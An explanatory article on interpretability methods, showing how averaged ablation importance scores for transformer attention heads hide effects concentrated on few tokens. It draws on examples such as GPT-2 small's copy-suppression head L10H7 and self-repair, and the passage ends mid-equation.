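# How averaged importance scores hide attention heads that matter on only a few tokens

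## How removing a head is turned into an importance score

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, contains many small units called attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. To find out what a head contributes, researchers often remove it and measure how much worse the model's predictions become, a procedure called ablation. They usually summarize the damage over a whole test set as a single number per head, called an importance score. Researchers use these scores to explain how models work, and engineers use them to choose which heads to delete to make a model smaller or faster.

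### Tokens, loss and heads

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of rarer words, digits or punctuation marks. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, measured in nats. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats, and if it was 0.01, the loss is 4.61 nats. Each extra nat means that the correct token's probability fell by a factor of about 2.7.

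Much of the later work on ablation relies on the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer in turn reads the vector at a position, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The vector at any point is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. This sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into one number per vocabulary token, called the token's logit, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities.

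The attention heads in a layer run in parallel. For each position, a head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from them, multiplies the sum by its own output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream. Textbooks usually describe joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the two descriptions are mathematically the same. The additive description is more convenient here because removing a head means changing one term in a sum.

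The change still has to happen in the right place in the code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that blanked out a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output. The layer's output matrix had already mixed all the heads together by then, so the slice did not correspond to any one head. Huang compared this with the correct procedure on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The two sets of 144 head scores were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the five highest-scoring heads in each set did not overlap.

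### What to put in the head's place

Later layers expect some vector from the head, so an ablation has to supply one. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over some set of texts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the output that the same head produced on a different, randomly chosen text.

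These remove different things. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split a head's output at position t on input x into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output and δ(x) is the part that varies with the input. Zero ablation deletes both. Mean ablation deletes only δ(x). Resample ablation replaces δ(x) with its value from another text.

A head whose output hardly varies can look important under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation because zero is an arbitrary point that can take the model well outside its normal range of activity, so the replacement value itself may cause some of the measured damage. Park and colleagues still chose zero ablation because their prompts, open-ended mathematics problems, differed too much in length and content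 to build a good average, and because mean ablation barely separated one group of heads from another in a pilot run. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat all three methods as different, uncalibrated doses of the same intervention. On that view, scores from two papers that used different replacements are not directly comparable, even for the same head in the same model.

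### Direct effect and total effect

A head can help a prediction by two routes. It may push up the correct token's logit itself, or it may supply information that later layers use. The first contribution is the head's direct effect. Because the final vector is a sum, one can estimate it without removing anything: take the head's own term in the sum and work out how much it adds to the correct token's logit. (The model rescales the sum before the last step, which makes this an approximation.)

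The total effect includes both the head's direct effect on the predictions and its effect through later layers. To measure it, one replaces the head's output during the run, lets every later layer respond, and compares the final predictions with those from the original run. *Successor Heads*, a 2023 study of heads that continue ordered sequences, describes how to measure the direct effect by replacing the output only after all the later layers have processed the original.

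A head's direct effect on the logit can differ a good deal from the total effect of ablating it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later parts of the model change their own contributions and make up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Ablation can also lower the logit by more than the head's direct contribution, when later layers depended on the head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which found self-repair after the removal of entire attention layers, warns that a ranking by total effect does not fully reflect how the intact network computes its answer. Such a ranking measures how well the rest of the model performs without each part.

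The total effect is still the natural quantity to measure for someone who wants to delete heads, because deleting a head also changes what the rest of the model computes. Most head-importance scores measure or approximate this effect.

### From token-level effects to one number

Let L(t) be the loss on token t with the model intact, and L₋ₕ(t) the loss on the same token with head h ablated. The token-level effect of the head is the difference:

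d_h(t) = L₋ₕ(t) − L(t)

A positive value means that the model predicted the token worse without the head. Some values are negative, which means that removing the head improved the prediction. Researchers normally ablate the head at every position in the text, as in the procedures that Li and Janson (2024) describe in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The effect on token t can therefore include damage that began at an earlier position and reached t through other heads.

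The usual importance score is the mean of these differences over the N tokens of a test set:

D_h = (1/N) Σ d_h(t)

In an invented example, the intact model has losses of 0.2, 1.5, 0.7 and 3.0 nats on four tokens. With the head ablated, the losses are 0.2, 1.4, 0.7 and 4.3. The token-level effects are 0, −0.1, 0 and 1.3, and the score is their average, 0.3 nats. Subtracting the intact model's average loss from the ablated model's gives the same number, and most people compute the score this way, which doesn't require looking at the individual differences. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), for instance, defines its ablation score as the difference in loss on a dataset before and after the ablation.

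### Michel, Levy and Neubig's experiment

The practice of scoring heads by removing them one at a time goes back to Michel, Levy and Neubig's *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), which a recent review of the method, Kadem and Zheng's *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), credits with introducing it. Michel, Levy and Neubig multiplied each head's output by a mask variable, ξ_h. Setting ξ_h = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting ξ_h = 0 removes the head's contribution, which is zero ablation as defined above.

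Michel and colleagues' main test case was a large English-to-French translation model. Its encoder processed the English sentence, and its decoder wrote the French one. The encoder had 6 layers of 16 heads, or 96 in all. They masked these heads one at a time, had the model translate a standard set of news sentences each time, and scored the translations with BLEU.

BLEU is a measure of how closely machine translations match translations by people. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, built it from counts of shared word sequences. For each sentence, one counts how many of the machine's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in a human reference translation. A cap on repeats stops a translation from scoring well by saying "the" seven times. One then adds up the matches over the entire test set and divides by the total number of sequences that the machine produced,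 which gives four precision values, p₁ to p₄. The score combines them:

BLEU = BP × exp(¼ Σ log pₙ)

BP penalizes output that is too short, and it also depends on the total length over the test set. The result lies between 0 and 1, though papers often multiply it by 100.

BLEU is therefore computed over a whole test set. It pools counts from all the sentences before dividing, so it is not a mean of sentence scores. Papineni and colleagues intended this, and noted that BLEU need only agree with human judgment on average over a corpus, while its scores for individual sentences will often disagree. That is reasonable for comparing two translation systems, but when BLEU is used to measure what one head does, the head's effects on individual tokens can't be recovered from the score.

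The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed that score by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of the 8 raised it. The largest fall was 0.53 points and the largest rise 0.24. Michel and colleagues used a strict threshold (p < 0.01), but about one of 96 tests would still be expected to pass it by chance. They saw a similar pattern in BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of its heads could each be removed on their own with little change in accuracy. They concluded that most heads are redundant at test time, given the rest of the model.

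The qualification "given the rest of the model" matters because these results come from removing one head at a time. When Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in a layer and removed the other fifteen, the translation model still worked well for most layers, but it lost 13.56 BLEU points when the layer was the last one connecting the decoder to the encoder. The single-head experiment showed that the pooled score barely changed, but some sentences may still have come out quite differently without the head.

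Michel and colleagues were concerned that their test sets were specific and rather small, so they repeated the removals on text from outside the original domain. The effects of removing each head correlated across the two test sets at above 0.5 for both models, so the ranking carries over to some extent between collections of text. But they again compared scores for whole test sets, and removing a head could hurt performance on quite different kinds of sentence in each.

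### The gradient score

Testing every head separately takes one pass over the test set per head. To prune many heads at once, Michel and colleagues wanted something cheaper, and they used the slope of the loss with respect to the mask:

I_h = E|∂L(x)/∂ξ_h|

Here L(x) is the loss on one example x, and E is the average over examples. Lowering ξ_h from 1 to 0 removes the head. If the loss changed linearly with ξ_h, the slope at 1 would give the full effect of removal, with the sign reversed. In a real network the change is not linear, so the slope is only an estimate. But a single forward and backward pass gives the slopes for all heads, so the estimate takes about as much compute as a training step. Pruning in order of I_h also preserved performance better than pruning in order of the measured single-head differences, which are slower to compute.

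Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial. Suppose a head has a slope of −2 on one example, where it helps, and +2 on another, where it hurts. The plain average is zero, the same as for a head that does nothing. With the absolute value, the average is 2, but the score no longer separates help from harm. Effects can also still cancel within a single example x. In translation, an example is a sentence with many tokens, and the signed effects on those tokens are added together before the absolute value is taken, so a head's help with one word can cancel its harm to another.

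With the absolute value, I_h is still an average over examples, so a large value on a few of them adds to the score only in proportion to how often such examples occur.

### The same scores today

Both kinds of score are still in use. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, call the gradient score "widely adopted" as a criterion for pruning heads and use it as one of two components in their own score. They added the second component because a head that concentrates its attention on a few tokens and a head that spreads it widely can receive similar gradient scores. This concern is about how a head distributes its attention, which is a separate question from which predictions get worse when the head is removed.

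Huang's October 2026 study builds directly on the 2019 experiment. After correcting the code, Huang zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and ranked them by the mean drop in the log-probability of the correct answer, which is the mean of d_h(t). The test was a copying task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The top five heads had a mean effect of 0.412 nats on examples not used to choose them, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen sets of five. Averaging is easier to defend here than in most settings because every example requires the same operation.

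On ordinary text, removing a head with a mean effect of 0.03 nats may raise the loss by about that much on every token, or by a full nat on three tokens in a hundred and not at all on the rest. The score is the same in both cases, and only the individual values of d_h(t) show which tokens are affected.

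## What averaging does to an effect concentrated on few tokens

Suppose that in a hypothetical model, removing head A adds 2 nats to the loss on one token in 1,000 and changes nothing elsewhere, while removing head B adds 0.004 nats on every token. Averaged over all tokens, A's importance score is 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 nats and B's is 0.004 nats. A ranking by the mean puts B first, so an engineer who deletes the lower-ranked head will delete A.

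A matters far more than B on the tokens that depend on A. Removing A adds two nats of loss on those tokens, which divides the correct token's probability by e², or about 7.4, so a probability of 0.5 drops to 0.07. Removing B lowers the same probability from 0.5 to 0.498.

### Dilution

Suppose that removing a head adds m nats on a fraction p of tokens and nothing on the rest. The mean effect is

D = p × m + (1 − p) × 0 = pm

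Only the product of p and m survives.

The spread of the effects does depend on p and m separately. The mean of the squared effects is pm², and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance, pm² − p²m². The standard deviation is therefore

σ = m√(p(1 − p))

This comes to 0.063 nats for A, about 32 times the mean, and zero for B. Anyone who has kept the token-level effects can report this second number with almost no extra work, and readers could use it to tell the two heads apart.

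Dilution also occurs on prompts that researchers write to test a single skill. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) scored the connections, or edges, between a model's components one prompt at a time. For GPT-2 small, the prompts on subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to their wording. Prompts shared many of their most important edges with others in the same group and hardly any with prompts in the other group. The usual practice of averaging over all the prompts roughly halves the score of an edge that matters in only one of two equal groups.

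Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how much concentration an average conceals when the change is to a whole model. The study compared compressed models with their originals using KL divergence, a measure of how far the changed model's predicted distribution lies from the original one. It included this ratio:

J = mean of √KL(t) / √(mean of KL(t))

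J equals 1 when every token has the same divergence, and it falls as the divergence concentrates on fewer tokens. If the divergence is m on a fraction p of tokens and zero elsewhere, J is √p, which would be 0.03 for a pattern like A's. Felicio found a median J of 0.38 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.75 on natural text. Equal damage to 14 and 56 per cent of the tokens, with none elsewhere, would give the same values. In pruned models, *ReCal* (2026) found that the worst-hit fifth of tokens carried about 82 per cent of the damage. Compressing a model changes many parts at once, so a single head's effect could be more or less concentrated than this.

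### How many tokens a reliable average needs

An average over n independent tokens has a typical error of σ/√n. Dividing by the mean gives the relative error:

r = √((1 − p)/(pn)), and so n = (1 − p)/(p r²)

The size of the damage, m, cancels out, so the required sample is the same whether the damage is 4 nats or 2 on each affected token. The same formula applies to simulations of rare accidents and failures. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives it as 1/(p r²), which is nearly identical when p is small.

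The heads in the table all have a mean effect of 0.002 nats. Estimating that mean for head A with a relative error of 10 per cent requires 99,900 tokens. A sample of that size contains about 100 of the tokens on which A matters, and a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10.

| Share of tokens affected | Extra loss on each (nats) | Fall in the correct token's probability | Tokens needed for 10% error |
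|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.02 | 2% | 900 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 18% | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 (head A) | 2 | 86% | 99,900 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 8 | 99.97% | 399,900 |

In 37 per cent of 1,000-token samples, none of A's tokens appear and A scores exactly zero. Another 37 per cent contain one, and A scores below B. A ties with B in the 18 per cent that contain two, and ranks above B in the 8 per cent that contain three or more. Larger samples reduce this variation, but they make B rank first more reliably, because B's true mean is higher.

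Pruning and other compression methods often compute their scores on fairly small samples. The calibrated methods in Felicio's study used 128 windows of 512 tokens, or 65,536 in total. If tokens were independent, that would give an error of about 12 per cent for A. If a head mattered on one token in 100,000, about half of such samples would contain none of the tokens it mattered on.

But tokens in the same document are not independent. *Beyond word frequency* (2009) compared "theory" and "also" in an online discussion group, where each appeared about once every 820 words on average. "Also" appeared at nearly random intervals, while "theory" came in bursts separated by long gaps. Rarer words are generally burstier, according to *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015). If A's tokens are rare words or names, a few documents may contain most of them.

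Survey statisticians correct for this with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. With 500-token documents and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 6. A sample of 100,000 tokens then gives as much information as about 16,700 independent ones, and measuring A to within 10 per cent takes about 600,000 tokens. The 0.01 is illustrative; the true value depends on the head and the text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that when results within a cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation. Felicio's calibration set would then count as only 128 observations.

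Templated prompts are easier to average over. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define an edge's importance as its expected effect over all inputs, which researchers estimate with a sample mean. When they measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. At that ratio, 25 prompts are enough to reduce the error to 10 per cent. But when they redrew the data and selected important edges with faster, approximate scores, on average only 56 per cent of the edges in either of two selections appeared in both. The approximations added their own noise, and a small change in score can move an edge across the cutoff.

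### Sparse, skewed and power-law effects

Researchers use "heavy-tailed" loosely for several patterns that affect an average in different ways.

A's effect is sparse, meaning it is zero on most tokens. It never exceeds 2 nats, so its variance is finite and the error of the average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The sample still has to be large because p is small. Even the exact mean doesn't show which tokens are affected or how badly.

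A skewed effect may occur on every token, with many small values and a long tail of larger ones. In a lognormal distribution, for example, the logarithm of the effect follows a bell curve. The variance is again finite, but how quickly the average settles depends on the spread. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, found that lognormal data behave much like bell-curve data when the spread is small and much like a power law when it is large. Losses on individual tokens can be very skewed even in an intact model. In *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026), a few extreme values dominate the token-level figures for program code.

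Under a power law, the chance of an effect larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α) once x is large. A smaller exponent α means more extreme values. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the error of the average no longer shrinks as n^(−1/2). For α between 1 and 2, it shrinks roughly as n^(1/α − 1). With α = 1.5, cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data instead of 100. The errors also follow a "stable" distribution instead of a bell curve, as *On the asymptotic distribution of the mean absolute deviation about the mean* (2014) explains, so ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable. If α is 1 or less, the mean itself is infinite, and *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) warns that the sample average then grows without limit.

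An average can converge slowly even when the variance is finite. Taleb calculated that it takes 543 observations from a one-sided power law with α = 3, whose variance is finite, to give an average as stable as 30 observations from a bell curve. For the "80/20" pattern, with α of about 1.14, it takes more than a billion additional observations.

In most current transformers, token-level effects cannot follow a power law to arbitrarily large values, because the model rescales the final vector before computing the logits, which caps the loss on any token. The variance is therefore finite, and the average will eventually converge at the ordinary rate. But that can take a very large sample, and *Beyond Catoni* (2023) cautions that large, rare values can make a sample mean perform very badly before then. A power law might still describe the effects over a limited range, but this would be hard to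 establish from a plot because lognormal data can look the same over such a range, as *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) notes.

Estimators that resist extreme values can obscure a sparse effect more than a plain average does. The median-of-means method splits the sample into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of those averages. With batches of 100 tokens, about 90 per cent would contain none of A's tokens, so the method would return zero.

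### What accuracy and BLEU leave out

Accuracy and similar metrics lose information before any averaging begins. Accuracy counts only whether the correct answer had the highest probability. If removing A lowers the probability of a surname from 0.02 to 0.003, the model was probably wrong both before and after, so accuracy stays the same. A much smaller effect can change accuracy if the correct answer and another option are almost equally probable. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compression changed a model's answers more often when its top two options were close in probability.

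BLEU, the translation score in Michel and colleagues' experiment, also changes only if the output text changes. In the worst case for A, every affected token is a word in a translation and goes from right to wrong. Losing one word in 1,000 removes about 0.1 per cent of the matching single words, 0.2 per cent of the pairs, 0.3 per cent of the triples and 0.4 per cent of the runs of four. If the affected words had matched the reference about as often as other words, a BLEU score of 36 would fall by about 0.09 points. The largest fall that Michel and colleagues saw from removing one head was 0.53 points.

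The affected words may also be the ones that carry the meaning. Gowda, Lignos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Macro-Average* that BLEU gives every output token equal weight, so common words dominate the score. They proposed scoring each distinct word separately and then averaging over the vocabulary, which gives a rare word as much weight as "the". Two French-to-English systems with BLEU scores of 31.1 and 31.2 scored 41.6 and 33.6 on this measure. The new measure was a poor guide to fluency, which depends more on common words.

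The cancellation that led Michel and colleagues to use absolute values affects accuracy too. Across seven benchmarks, Dutta and colleagues found that compression changed accuracy by no more than about 2 per cent, while up to 13.6 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong. They noted that average loss has the same weakness. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found frequent cancellation between prompts when they altered single components, so they also averaged absolute values. KL divergence avoids the problem because it is never negative. For example, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) scores ablations by averaging KL divergence over all generated tokens. Avoiding cancellation doesn't help with head A, because its effects all have the same sign and so average 0.002 with or without absolute values.

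### When the mean is the right score

The mean is the right quantity for predicting how much total loss a removal will add on text like the test set. Over a million tokens, removing A adds 2,000 nats and removing B adds 4,000. An engineer who kept A because removing it raises the loss sharply on a few tokens, and deleted B instead, would end up with a higher total loss. Total loss matters in practice when a program uses a language model to compress text, because the size of the compressed file grows in proportion to it.

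Speculative decoding is another case where every token counts equally. A small, fast model proposes tokens, and a larger one accepts or rejects them. When the models choose tokens by sampling, the chance of acceptance at each position is one minus the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities. Predicting how many proposals the larger model will accept requires the average of this chance over tokens. Felicio's predictions from this average had typical errors of 1.0 to 1.3 per cent.

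Averages also rank models more reliably when the text stays the same. Felicio tested whether average KL correctly ordered pairs of compressed models whose rates of changed top predictions differed by at least 10 per cent. It misordered 0.2 per cent of pairs when both models came from the same original and were tested on the same text, but 10.8 per cent when models and texts both varied. Dutta and colleagues similarly allow that accuracy alone may be enough if the eventual use closely matches the benchmark.

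The order of A and B depends on both the choice of text and the equal weighting of tokens. A has the higher mean if its tokens make up more than one in 500 tokens, instead of one in 1,000, in the text that people actually use the model for. A also has the higher mean on the original text if errors are weighted by how much they matter and an error on one of A's tokens matters slightly more than twice as much as an error elsewhere. In a medical record, where A's tokens might be drug names, both could easily be true.

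## How one head's effect is spread over tokens in real text

The fullest published measurements of a single head on ordinary text are for L10H7 in GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero). In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data, and found that 5 per cent of tokens accounted for half of its benefit. Its effect is much less concentrated than that of the invented head A, which fell entirely on one token in 1,000, but still far from the even spread of head B.

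### What L10H7 does

After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head L10H7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that the model completes the phrase with "love" when they remove the head.

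The head's weights also suggest that it suppresses the token it attends to, for most of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues calculated how L10H7 would change the logits if it attended only to a single token. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "to".

Copy suppression helps only where a word has already appeared, earlier layers predict it again, and a different word comes next. Many positions in a text don't meet those conditions, which helps explain why the head's benefit is uneven.

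### Half of the benefit on 5 per cent of tokens

To find the tokens that depended on L10H7, McDougall and colleagues used mean ablation and compared the loss on each completion, meaning each prediction of a next token. The 5 per cent of completions with the greatest effect held half of the head's "loss reducing effect". They then sampled from this group and counted a completion as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

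- Just before L10H7 acted, the model's ten likeliest predictions included a word from the preceding text.
- That word was one of the two tokens to which the head attended most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the sampled completions, 80 per cent met all three criteria. This figure covers only the tokens on which the head matters most, and the share among all tokens could be quite different.

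If 5 per cent of tokens hold half of a total, their average is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 times the overall mean. A head with a mean effect of 0.01 nats would have an average effect of 0.1 nats on those tokens and about 0.005 on the others. For comparison, in an exponential distribution, a common model for quantities with many small values and progressively fewer large ones, the top fraction q holds this share of the total:

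q(1 − ln q)

With q = 0.05 this is 20 per cent, so the top tokens average only four times the mean.

McDougall and colleagues do not specify whether "half" means half of the gross benefit, which counts only the completions that the head improves, or half of the net benefit, which also subtracts the harm to completions that it makes worse. Without knowing which they mean, we can't tell exactly how much heavier L10H7's tail is. Suppose that the head lowers the loss by a total of 300 nats on some tokens and raises it by 100 on others, for a net benefit of 200. Half of the gross benefit is then 150 nats, or 75 per cent of the net, while half of the net benefit is 100 nats, or 33 per cent of the gross.

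The exponential comparison is also fairer if it leaves out the tokens that the head harms, because an exponential distribution has no negative values. L10H7 helps on only slightly more than half of completions, so the top 5 per cent of all completions are nearly the top 10 per cent of those it helps. In an exponential distribution, that group would have about 33 per cent of the gross benefit. If L10H7's 50 per cent is a share of the gross benefit, it is clearly higher than this. If it is a share of the net benefit, the group's share of the gross benefit is below 50 per cent, and in the example with 300 and 100 nats it would match the exponential almost exactly.

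Even on the gross reading, one tail share does not determine the shape of the distribution. If effects are never negative, a lognormal distribution with a spread (σ) of 1.64 puts half of the total in the top 5 per cent of tokens. So does a power law with an exponent of about 1.3, or a head with one fixed effect on 5 per cent of tokens and a much smaller one everywhere else. These three distributions would behave very differently in a small sample. Shares for the top 1 per cent and the top 0.1 per cent would help to tell them apart.

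### How much of the effect copy suppression explains

McDougall and colleagues also tested how much of L10H7's behavior could be explained by copy suppression. They built an ablation that removes everything else the head does. At each position, it keeps information only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most expects to come next. From each of those tokens, it keeps only the information that lowers that token's own logit.

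They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, using KL divergence averaged over OpenWebText, and compared this with ordinary mean ablation:

effect explained = 1 − (average KL, keeping copy suppression) / (average KL, mean ablation)

If mean ablation gave an average KL of 0.020 and the selective ablation gave 0.005, copy suppression would explain 75 per cent of the effect. For L10H7, it explained 76.9 per cent.

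To see whether copy suppression explained the head's effect equally well across tokens, they sorted the completions by the KL divergence that mean ablation caused and divided them into 100 equal groups. Copy suppression explained 88.1 per cent of the effect in the most affected group, so it must explain less than the overall 76.9 per cent in the other 99 groups taken together. The overall figure is one average divided by another, so completions with large effects count for more in it, and it is a poor guide to a typical token.

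Some of the 76.9 per cent may not be specific to copy suppression. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same kinds of restriction to other heads in layers 9 to 11, many of those heads kept more than half their effect, although none kept as much as L10H7.

The results for loss differ more sharply. Copy suppression explained 82 per cent of the head's net effect on the loss but only 45 per cent of the absolute effect, which ignores the sign of each change. Errors in opposite directions cancel only in the net figure. Copy suppression therefore accounts for most of the head's average usefulness but describes its effect on individual tokens much less accurately.

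Copy suppression explained more of the head's effect on the tokens where the loss changed most. It explained 73.3 per cent of the absolute effect in the most extreme percentile. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the overall figure is low because the head is not very useful in many cases.

KL divergence can also be small when the loss changes substantially. If removing a head halves the correct token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0005 and the other probabilities rise in proportion, the loss increases by 0.69 nats but the KL is only about 0.0002. Ranking tokens by KL can therefore leave out rare words that already had a low probability, even when removing the head makes them much less likely.

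### Heads that do harm on many tokens

L10H7 made the prediction worse on almost as many completions as it improved. This is probably partly because a repeated word is sometimes correct, and suppressing it then raises the loss.

McDougall and colleagues found that, on a random sample of OpenWebText, most heads in the late layers (9 to 11) had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. L8H10 and L9H5 had a harmful direct effect on most completions, even though their average direct effect was beneficial.

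For those two heads, the average benefit on the tokens they help must be larger than the average harm on the tokens they harm. A head that raises the loss by 0.01 nats on 60 per cent of tokens and lowers it by 0.05 on the other 40 per cent has a mean benefit of 0.014 nats, even though its median effect is harmful. The two heads are separate evidence that a minority of tokens can determine a head's mean, and unlike the tail share, this evidence does not depend on the gross or net reading.

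Copy suppression can do similar harm in tests of factual knowledge. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher et al. studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. The heads that favored the true answer did so by suppressing copying in general, and strengthening them could also suppress correct facts.

### How other parts of the model replace a missing head

The effects above are reduced because the rest of the model partly compensates when a head is removed. L10H7 has a near-duplicate in the next layer, L11H10, which also suppresses predictions that an earlier word will be repeated. L10H7 normally lowers the logit of "love" before L11H10 acts. When L10H7 is removed, the prediction of "love" reaches L11H10 at full strength and L11H10 lowers it more, so the loss rises by less than L10H7's own contribution would suggest.

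L10H7 can also take part in repairing the removal of an earlier head. McDougall and colleagues looked at sentences that introduce two people, for example John and Mary, and end with words such as "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "John". Three heads mainly do the work of copying the name "John" into the prediction, and L10H7 and L11H10 partly suppress it. The repair goes as follows:

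1. The researchers remove the three copying heads, so the model predicts "John" less strongly.
2. L10H7 and L11H10 now attend less to "John", because they respond to words that the model already expects.
3. They therefore lower its logit by less than before, which makes up for part of the lost copying.

This accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair by later parts of the model. Other heads, called backup heads, attended less to "John" when the copying heads had already predicted it. Once the copying heads were removed, the backup heads attended to "John" more and raised its logit themselves.

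Individual neurons can have a similar effect. Neurons are the units of a transformer's MLP layers, which process each position separately. If a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net gain is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

The model's final rescaling step also changes the logit. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size, S. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, and dividing by the new, smaller size S′ enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer, Rushing and Nanda derived this formula for the change in the correct token's logit:

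Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and S is 2 per cent larger than S′. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and losing the head's contribution subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

But most of that apparent repair does not reduce the loss, because the loss depends on the differences between logits. If the head did not directly affect a rival token with a logit of 14, the same rescaling raises that logit to 14.28. The correct token's lead over the rival still falls from 1 to 0.51, compared with 0.50 without rescaling. Self-repair can therefore look larger when measured in logits than in nats.

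All of these responses depend on how much the head contributes at a given position. Where it contributes a lot, a duplicate head can replace more of the lost output, a suppressing head or neuron can reduce its suppression by more, and the rescaling is often larger. Self-repair therefore tends to reduce the measured effect by the largest amount on the tokens where the head acts most strongly. Removing the same fraction of the effect on every token would leave the tail share unchanged, but removing a larger fraction on the top tokens would make the head's effect under ablation look more evenly spread across tokens than its direct contributions are.

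### Self-repair on the tokens with the largest direct effects

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on general training text in language models ranging from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, using a million tokens for most models. They recorded each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit, then resample-ablated the head and measured how much the logit changed.

For their main comparison, they kept only the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, because they had found that heads had significant direct effects on only a small share of tokens and that a comparison over all tokens would mostly reflect noise. This finding supports the idea that heads act on few tokens, but they did not report what fraction of each head's total direct effect fell on the 2 per cent.

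On these top tokens, the rest of the model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, by amounts that varied widely from head to head. Removing a head in an early layer often lowered the logit by more than the head's direct effect, because later layers had been using its output.

The averages hide large differences between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously. On some tokens, later parts of the model overcompensated, so the correct token's logit rose after the head was removed. For the other two heads, the size of the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in logit after removal.

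One of those two heads, L20H14, had substantial direct effects. The tokens it contributes to most would therefore be a poor guide to the tokens that change most when it is ablated. This matters for any method that estimates a head's tail from direct effects to avoid running ablations.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that the final rescaling repaired about 30 per cent of the direct effect on the top tokens. They had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. Without these limits and the selection of top tokens, dividing by direct effects close to zero produced percentages so extreme that the average was meaningless. They describe the 30 per cent as an indication of direction more than a precise measurement.

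The neurons involved in the repair also change with the text. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where the repair was strongest for one head in Pythia-160M, and listed the ten neurons that contributed most to it on each token. No neuron appeared on more than 16 per cent of the lists. A repair measured on one kind of prompt may therefore not generalize to another.

### Less repair in larger models

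Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the damage from the repair. They used the same kind of sentence about two people and measured the margin, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. They removed groups of retrieval heads, which find the correct name earlier in the sentence and raise its logit, and then applied this equation:

H = D − R − B − N

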